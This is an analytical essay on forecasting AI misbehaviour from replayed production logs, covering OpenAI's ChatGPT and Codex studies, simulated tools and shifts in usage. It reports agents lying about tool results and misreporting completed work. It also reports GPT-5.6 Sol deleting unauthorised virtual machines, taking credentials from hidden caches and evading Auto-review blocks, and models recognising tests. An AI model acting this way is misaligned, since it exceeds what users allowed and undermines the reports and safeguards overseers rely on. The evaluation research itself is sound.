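The strongest evidence for simulation comes from lying about tools (misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result). The rate of such lies tripled from one model to the next, so the old rate was a poor predictor, but the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2, while a developer who trusted the replay would have expected the problem to nearly disappear. The researchers attribute most of this error to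 differences between the replay and the real product, and say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did slightly worse than the old rates on the average score, which the researchers had registered in advance as their main test. They used a *sign-flip test*, which relies on the fact that if neither method were better, each category's difference in score could just as easily have gone the other way. The test goes through every combination of flipped signs, over a million for 20 categories, and p is the share of combinations that favour simulation at least as much as the real data do. Here p was 0.66, which is no support for simulation. Calculator hacking was not the only reason for simulation's worse average, since the old rates would still have had a marginally better average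 without it.

The researchers point out that simulation did better where accuracy mattered. It had a smaller error than the previous-rate baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI also considers large changes the most important to estimate correctly. That's reasonable, but selecting categories by how much their rates changed requires hindsight. It also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the baseline is by definition off by at least 1.5× in every category selected.

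Before release, a developer can identify only the categories in which the simulation *predicts* a large change. By the published rates, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate in four of them, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer in the other four. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a large predicted change is worth investigating and that the predicted rate is too unreliable to plan with.

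Part of the trouble is what Williams and colleagues describe as a fixed bias in the replay. Harassment is a clear case. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave a rate of 37.6, though the model's real rate was 56.0, and replaying GPT-5.4 gave 36.5. The replay was too low for both models, but the *change* between the two replays was nearly right. A forecaster can use this by multiplying the old production rate by the ratio of the two replays, so that a constant bias cancels:

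56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) ≈ 54.4

The actual rate was 63.4, so the correction reduces the error from 1.74× to 1.17×. Across the nine categories of disallowed content that have the necessary figures, the median error is about 1.25× with the correction, compared with 1.5× for the uncorrected forecast and 1.4× for the old rate. This correction was calculated after the outcomes were known and on very few categories, so testing whether it works would require registering it in advance for another release.

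### New kinds of failure

The previous-rate baseline cannot estimate the rate of a misbehaviour that nobody has counted before, however much data it uses. Step 3 of the procedure, the audit, is meant to address this. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit found nothing new. In the sample of about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that frequency would turn up about 20 times, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is only about one in 200.

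This conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit catches every new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. The only evidence for this is one retrospective test, in which the researchers ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found calculator hacking. The audit would therefore have revealed that behaviour before release. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study, so it was about the easiest to find. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited.

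### What changed after registration

The researchers published every version of their forecasts, which is helpful because the results depend on the version. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. The production sample covered 12 to 26 March, but by their account nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The April forecasts were therefore made after the release but without knowledge of the outcomes.

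Then, with the outcomes in view, the team found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. Somebody had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than old rates in | p | Better than Challenging Prompts in | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
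| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

GPT-5.4's real rate for fabricated facts was 322, which is far from the miscopied baseline of 74 but quite close to the correct one of 268. Correcting that one number accounts for the whole change in the average score between the second and third rows, from favouring simulation to favouring the old rates.

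The forecasts OpenAI made before release did not significantly beat either baseline. The April forecasts convincingly beat Challenging Prompts, but the version they beat contained an error. With the error corrected, p is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers say the result should not count as confirmatory. Replay probably forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts, but it seems nobody has yet shown that it beats the previous model's rates on average.

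### Did the conversations change, or was the replay unfaithful?

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can be wrong for two reasons. People may have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4 than they brought to GPT-5.2, or the replay may not have behaved like the real product. Williams and colleagues separate these with one extra run. They write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 continuing prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, which is the forecast. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they could also run 5.4→5.4, in which GPT-5.4 continues prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

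(5.4→5.2) / production = [(5.4→5.2) / (5.4→5.4)] × [(5.4→5.4) / production]

The left-hand bracket is the prefix error. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and replay but different prefixes. The right-hand bracket, the environment error, compares the replay with the real product, using prefixes from the same deployment.

The two errors can cancel. For example, if the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the 5.4→5.4 run gives 10 and the 5.4→5.2 run gives 20, then the replay halves the rate, the old prefixes double it, and the forecast is exactly right. So a small total error doesn't prove that the conversations stayed the same.

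The largest errors came mainly from the replay environment, which somewhat surprised the researchers. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. They suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline differed from the one used in production, and they have since fixed this.

The 2.5× prefix error is the study's most useful number for estimating how often situations arise. Both runs use GPT-5.4, so the model's tendency to misbehave in a given situation is the same. If the rate of hateful replies differs between the runs, conversations that lead GPT-5.4 to give such replies must be more common in one set of prefixes than in the other. The prefix error therefore measures a change in how often certain situations arise, weighted by how badly GPT-5.4 handles them. No other published result appears to come closer to measuring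 the effect of usage shift, and this one suggests that the effect was moderate between two neighbouring ChatGPT models.

The figure, however, mixes changes in users with the chat equivalent of agent-created situations, because the prefixes from each model's deployment contain that model's earlier replies. If GPT-5.4 lets a conversation drift somewhere that GPT-5.2 would have steered away from, the later prefixes will contain more trouble even if the same people asked for the same things. Looking only at the first message of each conversation, before any model has replied, would isolate the effect of changed users, but it would discard the later turns of long conversations, where a model's own influence builds up.

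The time of year also affects the comparison. GPT-5.2's conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and GPT-5.4's from the second half of March, so only the first set includes Christmas. Chance also matters for the rarest categories. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 prefixes, as its sample sizes suggest, that forecast rests on two or three replies, and one more or one fewer would have changed it by a third or more.

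The biggest reservation is that the two deployments were very similar. Both models were chat assistants in the same product, released about three months apart, with broadly the same kinds of users. The researchers warn against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a step change in what a model can do. Giving an agent access to production databases for the first time would be such a change. Situations that depend on that access would have a frequency of zero in the old logs, and adjusting that estimate by a factor of 2.5 would not correct it.

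A developer can't compute the prefix error for a coming release, because that requires the new model's traffic, but it can compute the error for the previous release. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.4, it already had conversations from both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and could have compared 5.2→5.1 with 5.2→5.2 to measure the prefix error for GPT-5.2. That error gives a rough margin of error for the next release if it changes the product about as much as the last one did. If it changes the product more, the margin is too narrow.

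### Which weeks of logs to use

Williams and colleagues sampled from nearly the whole life of each older model because they thought a long window would cover more kinds of use and average out seasonal changes. They later doubted this choice. When they compared weekly rates, the median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, so a typical category's rate changed more from week to week under one model than it did when OpenAI replaced the model. Above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest jumps tended to come with a new model.

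OpenAI also changed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use, so not all of the weekly variation comes from users. Some of it must also be chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. Hateful replies occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns, an average of between one and two cases a week, and a count that small will often double or fall to zero by chance.

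The researchers tentatively conclude that forecasts would improve if the prefixes came only from the most recent traffic. This would leave fewer conversations to sample from, but ChatGPT has so many that OpenAI could draw more of them from a shorter period. A company with a small agent product doesn't have that option. If it has 200 hazardous sessions a year, the last two weeks contain about eight, and the chance variation in a count of eight (a standard deviation of nearly three, or 35%) could easily outweigh any gain from using recent traffic.

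A forecaster unsure which window of traffic to use might run the forecast twice, once on the last few weeks and once on the whole period. If the two forecasts agree, the choice doesn't matter much. If they differ by a factor of two, the frequency is changing, and a forecast for next month should have an interval at least that wide. A long window can also show how much the rate varies in an ordinary month under an unchanged model, which a short one can't. Without knowing that, it's hard to tell whether a difference between two models is more than ordinary variation.

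### Older, public logs

Williams and colleagues tested how much accuracy a forecaster would lose by using logs that are years old and come from a different source. They used WildChat, a public collection of anonymised conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the resulting failure rates with those in production.

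Predictions from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT traffic. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations took place two to three years earlier, with much weaker models, and came from a self-selected group of people. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Presumably the old prefixes work this well because much ordinary misbehaviour comes from the model itself and appears in all sorts of conversations. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared on WildChat prefixes at about the same rate as in real use, although the models in the original chats had never done it.

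Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories, with less reassuring results. The forecasts correlated with production rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An error that large could be the difference between a few dozen cases a month and several hundred.

The errors were also very uneven. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect most closely with agentic work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the raw errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. They give an average error of only 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, so one or two very large misses probably account for the 37. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting,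 so very few could include a long task with tools and a half-finished job. The production rates in this comparison come from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding product, so real agent traffic might differ from WildChat even more than ChatGPT traffic does.

This half of the result matters more for forecasting an agent's hazards. Old chat logs can still be a fair test of habits that a model shows everywhere, but they are a poor guide to situations that depend on tools, because the logs mostly lack such situations.

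### What outside auditors can do with public logs

Researchers outside the companies don't have production logs, so WildChat may be their best substitute. They also lack the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which OpenAI's graders read to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5× to 3.1× in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger test, Sheahan and Carroll found an increase from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, as you would expect for a category that depends on reasoning the model left out of its answer.

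Sheahan and Carroll then had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify replies that were misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97. GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, the company that made it. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern and report that an older judge, o3, gave nearly the same order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so its agreement doesn't rule out that bias.

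Replaying the same prompts with every company's model compares the models fairly, since they all face the same situations. But because the prompts are the same, the comparison can't show which company's customers run into more problems. A company whose users mostly write code will see different hazards, at very different frequencies, from one whose users mostly want companionship, and the WildChat mix matches neither. An outside auditor can estimate how a model behaves in a given situation but has to rely on the company's figures for how often that situation arises.

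### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI has kept using the method but has published little evidence of whether its later forecasts were accurate. Before releasing GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, it again estimated rates of disallowed content on representative traffic. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 estimates because it had since changed the simulation so much that the production rates were no longer fully comparable with them. It promises to make such checks a priority.

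A developer that improves the replay or the graders after making a forecast can avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the version that produced the forecast and using it to score that forecast.

The same card does test the improved replay. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was 1.5×, as large as that of the complete GPT-5.4 forecasts, even though neither the model nor the traffic had changed. Some of the gaps could be noise, but several were too large for that. As long as the replay is off by 1.5× on a model's own conversations, a forecaster can't detect a usage shift of that size by comparing a replay with production. The forecaster would have to compare two replays, because the bias may then cancel.

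For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI compares two replays, one of GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest version) and one of GPT-5.5. It expects about 30% fewer replies that misrepresent work as complete, 10% fewer that conceal uncertainty, and no calculator hacking. It counts a change as significant at p < 0.1 and does not correct for testing many categories at once, so about one in ten unchanged categories would still appear to have changed by chance.

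One forecast has been roughly checked against real use. A replay of coding sessions from inside OpenAI suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also saw an increase "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its staff's use of the model, but it gives no figures for the match. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rest only on the earlier model's traffic. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported another simulation of internal coding work, which forecasts 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. OpenAI could now compare that forecast with what its monitors find.

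## Can old agent sessions show where a new agent would go?

In a chat, the user largely decides where the conversation goes, which helps explain why old prefixes could still test a new ChatGPT model fairly well. An agent decides more of what happens itself. It opens files, runs commands and either gets past an error or gives up, and each step affects which situations it can meet next. An earlier agent's logs cover only the situations that agent reached.

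Suppose users bring 10,000 coding tasks, and 100 of them allow the agent to write to a live database once it has repaired a script, passed the tests and connected to the server. The predecessor gets that far in 10% of those 100 tasks, so its logs contain 10 hazardous situations of this kind. With the same users, tasks and permissions, a successor that gets that far 50% of the time will meet 50. In the formula for the expected count, the share of sessions with a database within reach (pₖ) stays at 1%, while the chance that the hazard arises in such a session (hₖ) rises from 10% to 50%.

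All 50 are agent-created situations, since each arises only because the agent completed the earlier steps. The predecessor's other 90 logs end sooner, with a failed test or a question to the user. A perfect classifier would label those logs harmless, so its count of 10 would be right for the predecessor but only a fifth of the successor's 50. More logs wouldn't fix this, because with 100,000 tasks the predecessor would meet 100 such situations and the successor would still meet five times as many.

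A developer that records permissions can at least count the 100 tasks in which the agent had access to the database, and that count sets an upper limit on the successor's frequency. But the limit covers only access that comes with the task. The PocketOS agent, for example, got its root token by searching while it was working on a staging environment.

### How far an agent gets

A fivefold rise doesn't require a dramatically better agent. If 20 steps in a row have to succeed before the agent reaches the database, a predecessor that completes each step 89.1% of the time arrives in 10% of tasks. A successor that completes each step 96.6% of the time arrives in 50%. The same two success rates have very different effects on hazards at other depths:

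| Steps before the hazard | Predecessor arrives | Successor arrives | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 93% | 1.2× |
| 10 | 32% | 71% | 2.2× |
| 20 | 10% | 50% | 5× |
| 40 | 1% | 25% | 25× |

Real agents retry failed steps and work around them, so the true numbers will differ from those in this table. Old counts should still be more reliable for hazards near the start of a task than for hazards that come after a lot of successful work. A developer can note the step at which each logged hazard arose and rely less on the counts for late ones.

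An agent's persistence, as well as its skill, affects which situations it reaches. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more prone than GPT-5.5 to pursue a user's goal further than the user intended, especially under system prompts that stress persistence. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and removed working copies of code, possibly destroying uncommitted work. In another, a remote job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local machine and copied access tokens to the remote host. If an earlier agent had stopped when it couldn't find the named machines, its log would have shown only a wrong name, and nobody reading it would have predicted Sol's deletions.

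Newer agents don't always get into more hazardous situations than older ones. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes a test that begins just after an agent has hit a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the job, against the spirit of the restriction, in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. How an agent responds to the barrier also affects which situation it meets next. If 1,000 real sessions hit such a barrier and one workaround in ten used somebody else's credentials (an invented share), Sol would end up holding those credentials 64 times and Astra 19 times. The test mostly covers low-stakes cases and leaves out the product's safeguards, so real rates could be quite different.

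### Replaying 120,000 coding sessions

The most direct way to find out where a successor would go is to give it the old tasks and watch. The chance that it follows a particular path is a product over the steps t of that path:

P(path) = Πₜ P(actionₜ | history) × P(responseₜ | history, actionₜ)

The successor supplies the actions, but something else has to supply the file contents, error messages and query results that its tools return. The real systems would return the right responses, but as Williams and colleagues point out, an unreleased agent with access to live systems could leak data or do damage during the test, which are the harms the developer wants to forecast. Rebuilding every outside system as it stood during the original session is often infeasible.

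They had a language model write the responses instead. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 picked up each session at a user message and worked to the end of its turn. Whenever it called a tool, GPT-5.4 acted as a *tool simulator* and produced the response, with four aids:

- The original session. If GPT-5.5 made a call that was already in the log, the simulator could return the recorded result, and it could adapt that result for a similar call. This also reproduces failures, such as a service that was briefly down. Those are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
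- The codebase as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, including files that the version-control system didn't track. The simulator could run any command that needed no network or other outside state and return the actual output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, with examples of what each tool typically returns.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator could check what a request would probably have returned.

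The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to judge realism. It saw the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the endings apart. Each aid that the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up.

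One way to interpret these percentages is to assume that the judge recognises the simulation with certainty in a share x of the pairs and guesses at random in the rest. The simulation then passes in (1 − x)/2 of all pairs. Under this assumption, the judge recognised 77% of the simulations without the aids and 1% with them.

That is impressive for ordinary sessions but weak evidence about rare hazards. If the successor reaches the live database in 50 of 10,000 sessions, and the judge spots the simulation in all 50, the overall pass rate falls by only a quarter of a percentage point.

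The result also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 both wrote the tool responses and judged them, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The two endings came from different models, so the judge may have reacted to GPT-5.5's habits as well as to the tools. When OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulation passed in 42% of comparisons. By the same reading, the judge spotted the simulation in about 16% of them. A better judge could explain the drop, but the sessions and the model under test had also changed.

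OpenAI also ran a check that doesn't rely on a judge of realism. It had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in the original logs. OpenAI says the rates agreed "just about, within error bars", while GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. So the simulated tools don't seem to cause or prevent much misbehaviour. The comparison only measures misbehaviour, so it doesn't show whether the replayed sessions reached the same situations as the originals. OpenAI could test that by counting how many sessions in each set reached, for example, write access to a live system.

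### When the new agent leaves the recorded path

Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself is the easiest case for the simulator, because the model will often repeat the calls in the log and the simulator can look up the results. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

This is a serious problem for situations that the agent creates. In the example, at least 40 of the successor's 50 arrivals at the database happen in tasks where the predecessor never arrived, so the logs of those tasks contain no database response to copy. The recording is most useful in the sessions that the developer could already count from the logs.

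The other aids supply only part of the missing information. The container can run the repaired script but not the customer's server. Examples from other sessions show how a database formats its replies but not what this database contained. A read-only connection can return the contents but can't carry out a write. If the agent deletes a row and then queries the table, the connection still returns the row, so the simulator has to track the deletion and remove the row from the results, possibly over dozens of calls.

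The replay could also miss hazards that the snapshot doesn't include. The container would include an untracked project file containing a token. But credential caches like the ones GPT-5.6 Sol searched are probably elsewhere on the machine, and a replayed agent that looked for them would find nothing. The sample has a similar gap because the researchers could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code.

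Small errors in the simulator add up over a long path. Suppose each simulated step succeeds 98% of the time, when the correct rate is 96.6%. Over 20 steps, the successor then reaches the database in 67 of the 100 tasks instead of 50. If the simulator returns too many errors, the successor reaches the database less often but gets stuck more often, and a stuck agent is more likely to start looking for other people's tokens.

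The average realism score may not show any of this. For its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used a simulator with only the codebase and the original session, and the judge picked the real session just 52.5% of the time. The two simulators aren't strictly comparable, but the database of past calls and the read-only connections appear to have added little in an average session. They should matter more after the paths diverge, but an average over all sessions mostly hides that.

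A developer could record, for every replayed session, the step at which the new agent first makes a call with no close match in the log. It should count hazards before and after that step separately, because the later ones depend on simulated responses that may be wrong. To check the later ones, it could rebuild the environment with a working copy of the database and dummy data. That would be far too expensive for 120,000 sessions but feasible for the 50 that a first, simulated replay has picked out. It would still miss the sessions in which the simulated replay went wrong early.

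### The user's next message

OpenAI replays one turn. This captures more of what an agent does than of what a chatbot does, because a single request to an agent can set off a long series of tool calls. But the replay stops when the agent reports back, and what the user says next depends on the report. For example, the predecessor might report that a test failed, and the user would explain the test. If the successor instead reports that the migration works on the staging copy, the user may tell it to run the migration on production. The old logs don't contain that message because the predecessor never finished the migration.

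Feeding the logged messages to the new model doesn't solve the problem. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* describes a team whose new model won only 47% of comparisons against the old one, although the vendor's tests had ranked it clearly higher. From the second turn on, the users in the log were answering replies that the new model hadn't written. This is a single anecdote, but the same mismatch would occur with any agent that asks a different question or finishes a different part of the job.

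Prefixes from late in a session have the reverse problem, because they contain situations that the predecessor created. Suppose the predecessor asked for a password and the user pasted one in. A successor that takes over at that point has the password in its context, even if it would never have asked for it. Starting from the opening request avoids this but, as in chat, leaves out the later turns.

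Another language model could play the user. Simulating several turns brought no clear improvement for chat. It might for agents, but the simulated user would have to decide when to grant more access. If it granted access slightly too readily, it would inflate the count of hazardous situations, much as a tool that accepts requests too readily does.

### Sessions that stop early

Many logs end early because a user or safeguard stopped the agent. Suppose this happens halfway through 2,000 of 10,000 sessions, and a certain hazard arises in the second half of 1% of the other 8,000. The logs contain 80 cases. If the interrupted sessions would have been as hazardous as the rest, they would have added 20, making 100. Statisticians make this kind of assumption when patients drop out of a medical trial for reasons unrelated to their health.

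However, people interrupt agents when something looks wrong rather than at random, and safeguards are designed to do the same. If the hazard would have arisen in 5% of the interrupted sessions, the total would be 180. The developer can't tell from the logs alone whether 100 or 180 is closer to the true total.

The developer may not need to add the missing cases. If the same safeguard will stop the successor at the same point, the second half of those sessions won't happen after release either, and 80 is the right forecast. The missing cases should be included if the developer plans to relax the safeguard, if users will watch the successor less closely, or if the successor can get around the safeguard.

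A developer can test whether a new agent can get around a block by starting it where an old session's log stops. Codex has a protocol called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox and blocks the ones it considers unsafe. In a test that begins right after such a block, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra tried neither. If Sol's 5% rate held in practice, 1,000 blocks a month would lead to about 50 attempts to get past them.

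OpenAI built that test from constructed office tasks. A developer with logs could instead start from the points where a safeguard blocked the predecessor, keep the task and permissions that led to each block, and let the successor continue. The developer would then see the continuations that the safeguard had cut off, at least from those points.

### Whether the agent can tell

A replay can also mislead if the agent notices that it isn't real. For chat, the evidence is reassuring. Williams and colleagues had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and decide whether each was real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The conventional tests mostly had crude giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations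 that it mislabelled were mainly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about grading or oversight that lie outside the task. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of runs on conventional tests, depending on the group of tests. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

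These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing ChatGPT conversations, and they don't carry over to an agent that spends an hour working with simulated tools. In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI cautioned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use. The deleted row that reappears would be one such inconsistency. OpenAI also expects the problem to grow, because more capable models are better at noticing these inconsistencies. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. He thinks later versions will always be aware when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

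A developer can compare how often a model metagames in replayed sessions and in real ones. In a 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI reports that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations. At that rate, a replay of 54,000 sessions should contain about five cases. Fifty would be a clear sign that the model could tell the simulation from real use, while eight could easily be chance. The comparison works only as long as the model writes such thoughts down, and OpenAI warns that models may come to metagame without verbalising it.

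It isn't clear which way test awareness biases the results. OpenAI found that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect if models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI suggests that a model's guess about the test's purpose may help explain this. If an agent thinks a blocked route is a puzzle it is supposed to solve, it will push further than it would in a customer's system, and the replay will contain too many agent-created situations. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

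### Forecasts and later use

Comparing a forecast for an agent with its later sessions would settle many of these doubts, but few such comparisons seem to be public. The closest is OpenAI's rough check on GPT-5.6 Sol. In internal use, seriously unwanted actions rose about as much as predicted. OpenAI counted actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". It replayed every prefix with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the predicted rise came from the change of model and not from a change in the work.

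OpenAI forecast a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5, the same as for GPT-5.4. Because both rates are rounded to one digit, they could differ by a factor of nearly three. At that rate, even a sample of 120,000 sessions would contain only about 12 such cases, so chance could hide a sizeable change. OpenAI has since revised its severity levels and says they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which makes it harder to judge how accurate the old forecast was. OpenAI says it based the GPT-6 Astra forecast on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

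All of these forecasts concern misbehaviour. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI sorted the flagged sessions into recurring patterns, each defined by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. After human review, the patterns covered 86.4% of the flags. They help name the kinds of hazard, but they can't show how often a situation occurs, because a session in which the agent reached a live database and handled it well gets no flag.

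Because the GPT-5.6 forecast drew partly on staff's use of a pre-final Sol, its prefixes included situations that Sol had created. This makes the result weaker evidence for relying on predecessor logs, but using early traffic from the new model is sensible. If 2,000 early tasks with the successor include 20 with a live database within reach, and the agent reaches it in 10 of them, the developer has good evidence that hₖ is no longer 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%, or 27 to 73 situations per 10,000 tasks. This estimate is imprecise, but it excludes the predecessor's 10 per 10,000 and requires no simulated tools. It assumes that customers will give the agent the same work and access as the developer's staff do.

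## Do new capabilities change users, tasks and environments?

Even if a developer's staff try a new model first, a forecast for customers requires assumptions about who they will be, what they will ask for and what they will let the agent access. Last month's logs are a fair guide to next month's sessions if usage changes gradually, as forecasts usually assume, with people slowly gaining experience and a few new customers arriving at a time. But usage could also change suddenly if a new model does work that nobody gave the old one, or if a new product attracts people who have never used an agent. The old logs would then contain few of the relevant sessions.

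From one ChatGPT model to the next, changes in the conversations shifted misbehaviour rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, which looks like gradual drift. Agent usage has changed both gradually and in sudden jumps. Most of the jumps seem to come from new products, wider access or encouragement from employers, and few from a better model alone.

### Gradual change in Claude Code

The best evidence for drift comes from Anthropic's study of agents, which timed each turn in Claude Code from the moment Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, but you would expect a jump at each launch if better models were the only cause. Anthropic therefore suspects that growing trust,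 more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed.

The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. Old logs would therefore have predicted ordinary turns very well but the longest turns badly. The longest turns probably matter more for hazards, since an agent that works for 45 minutes has time to get past many obstacles. Their length grew smoothly but quickly, by roughly 20% a month, so a forecaster using three-month-old logs would have put them at little more than half their real length.

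The trend reversed after mid-January, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the new users may have changed the mix of sessions. It also suggests that people switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if every existing user carries on exactly as before. Suppose, as an extreme case, that new users contributed half of all turns and none of the long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the new 99.9th percentile would be the existing users' 99.8th.

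By their 750th session, users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users do. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of this rise may be people changing a setting they dislike. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The net effect on harm is unclear, because experienced users check fewer commands beforehand but stop more work midway.

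People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February, so those who reached 750 must have averaged about five sessions a day. Someone who dislikes handing over control may give up after 30 sessions, so auto-approval could appear to rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits.

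The same problem affects a finding from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. Those controls can't rule out that the less successful users had already stopped using Claude.

### New kinds of user

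The user base of Codex has changed much faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weekly active users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was fastest among non-developers who use it to edit documents, analyse spreadsheets or draft memos, or for personal projects. The paper's chart of this growth marks the launches of the macOS and Windows apps, the opening of Codex to OpenAI's Free and Go plans, and an app update for knowledge work. OpenAI was also releasing new models during these months, so we can't tell from the chart how much each change contributed.

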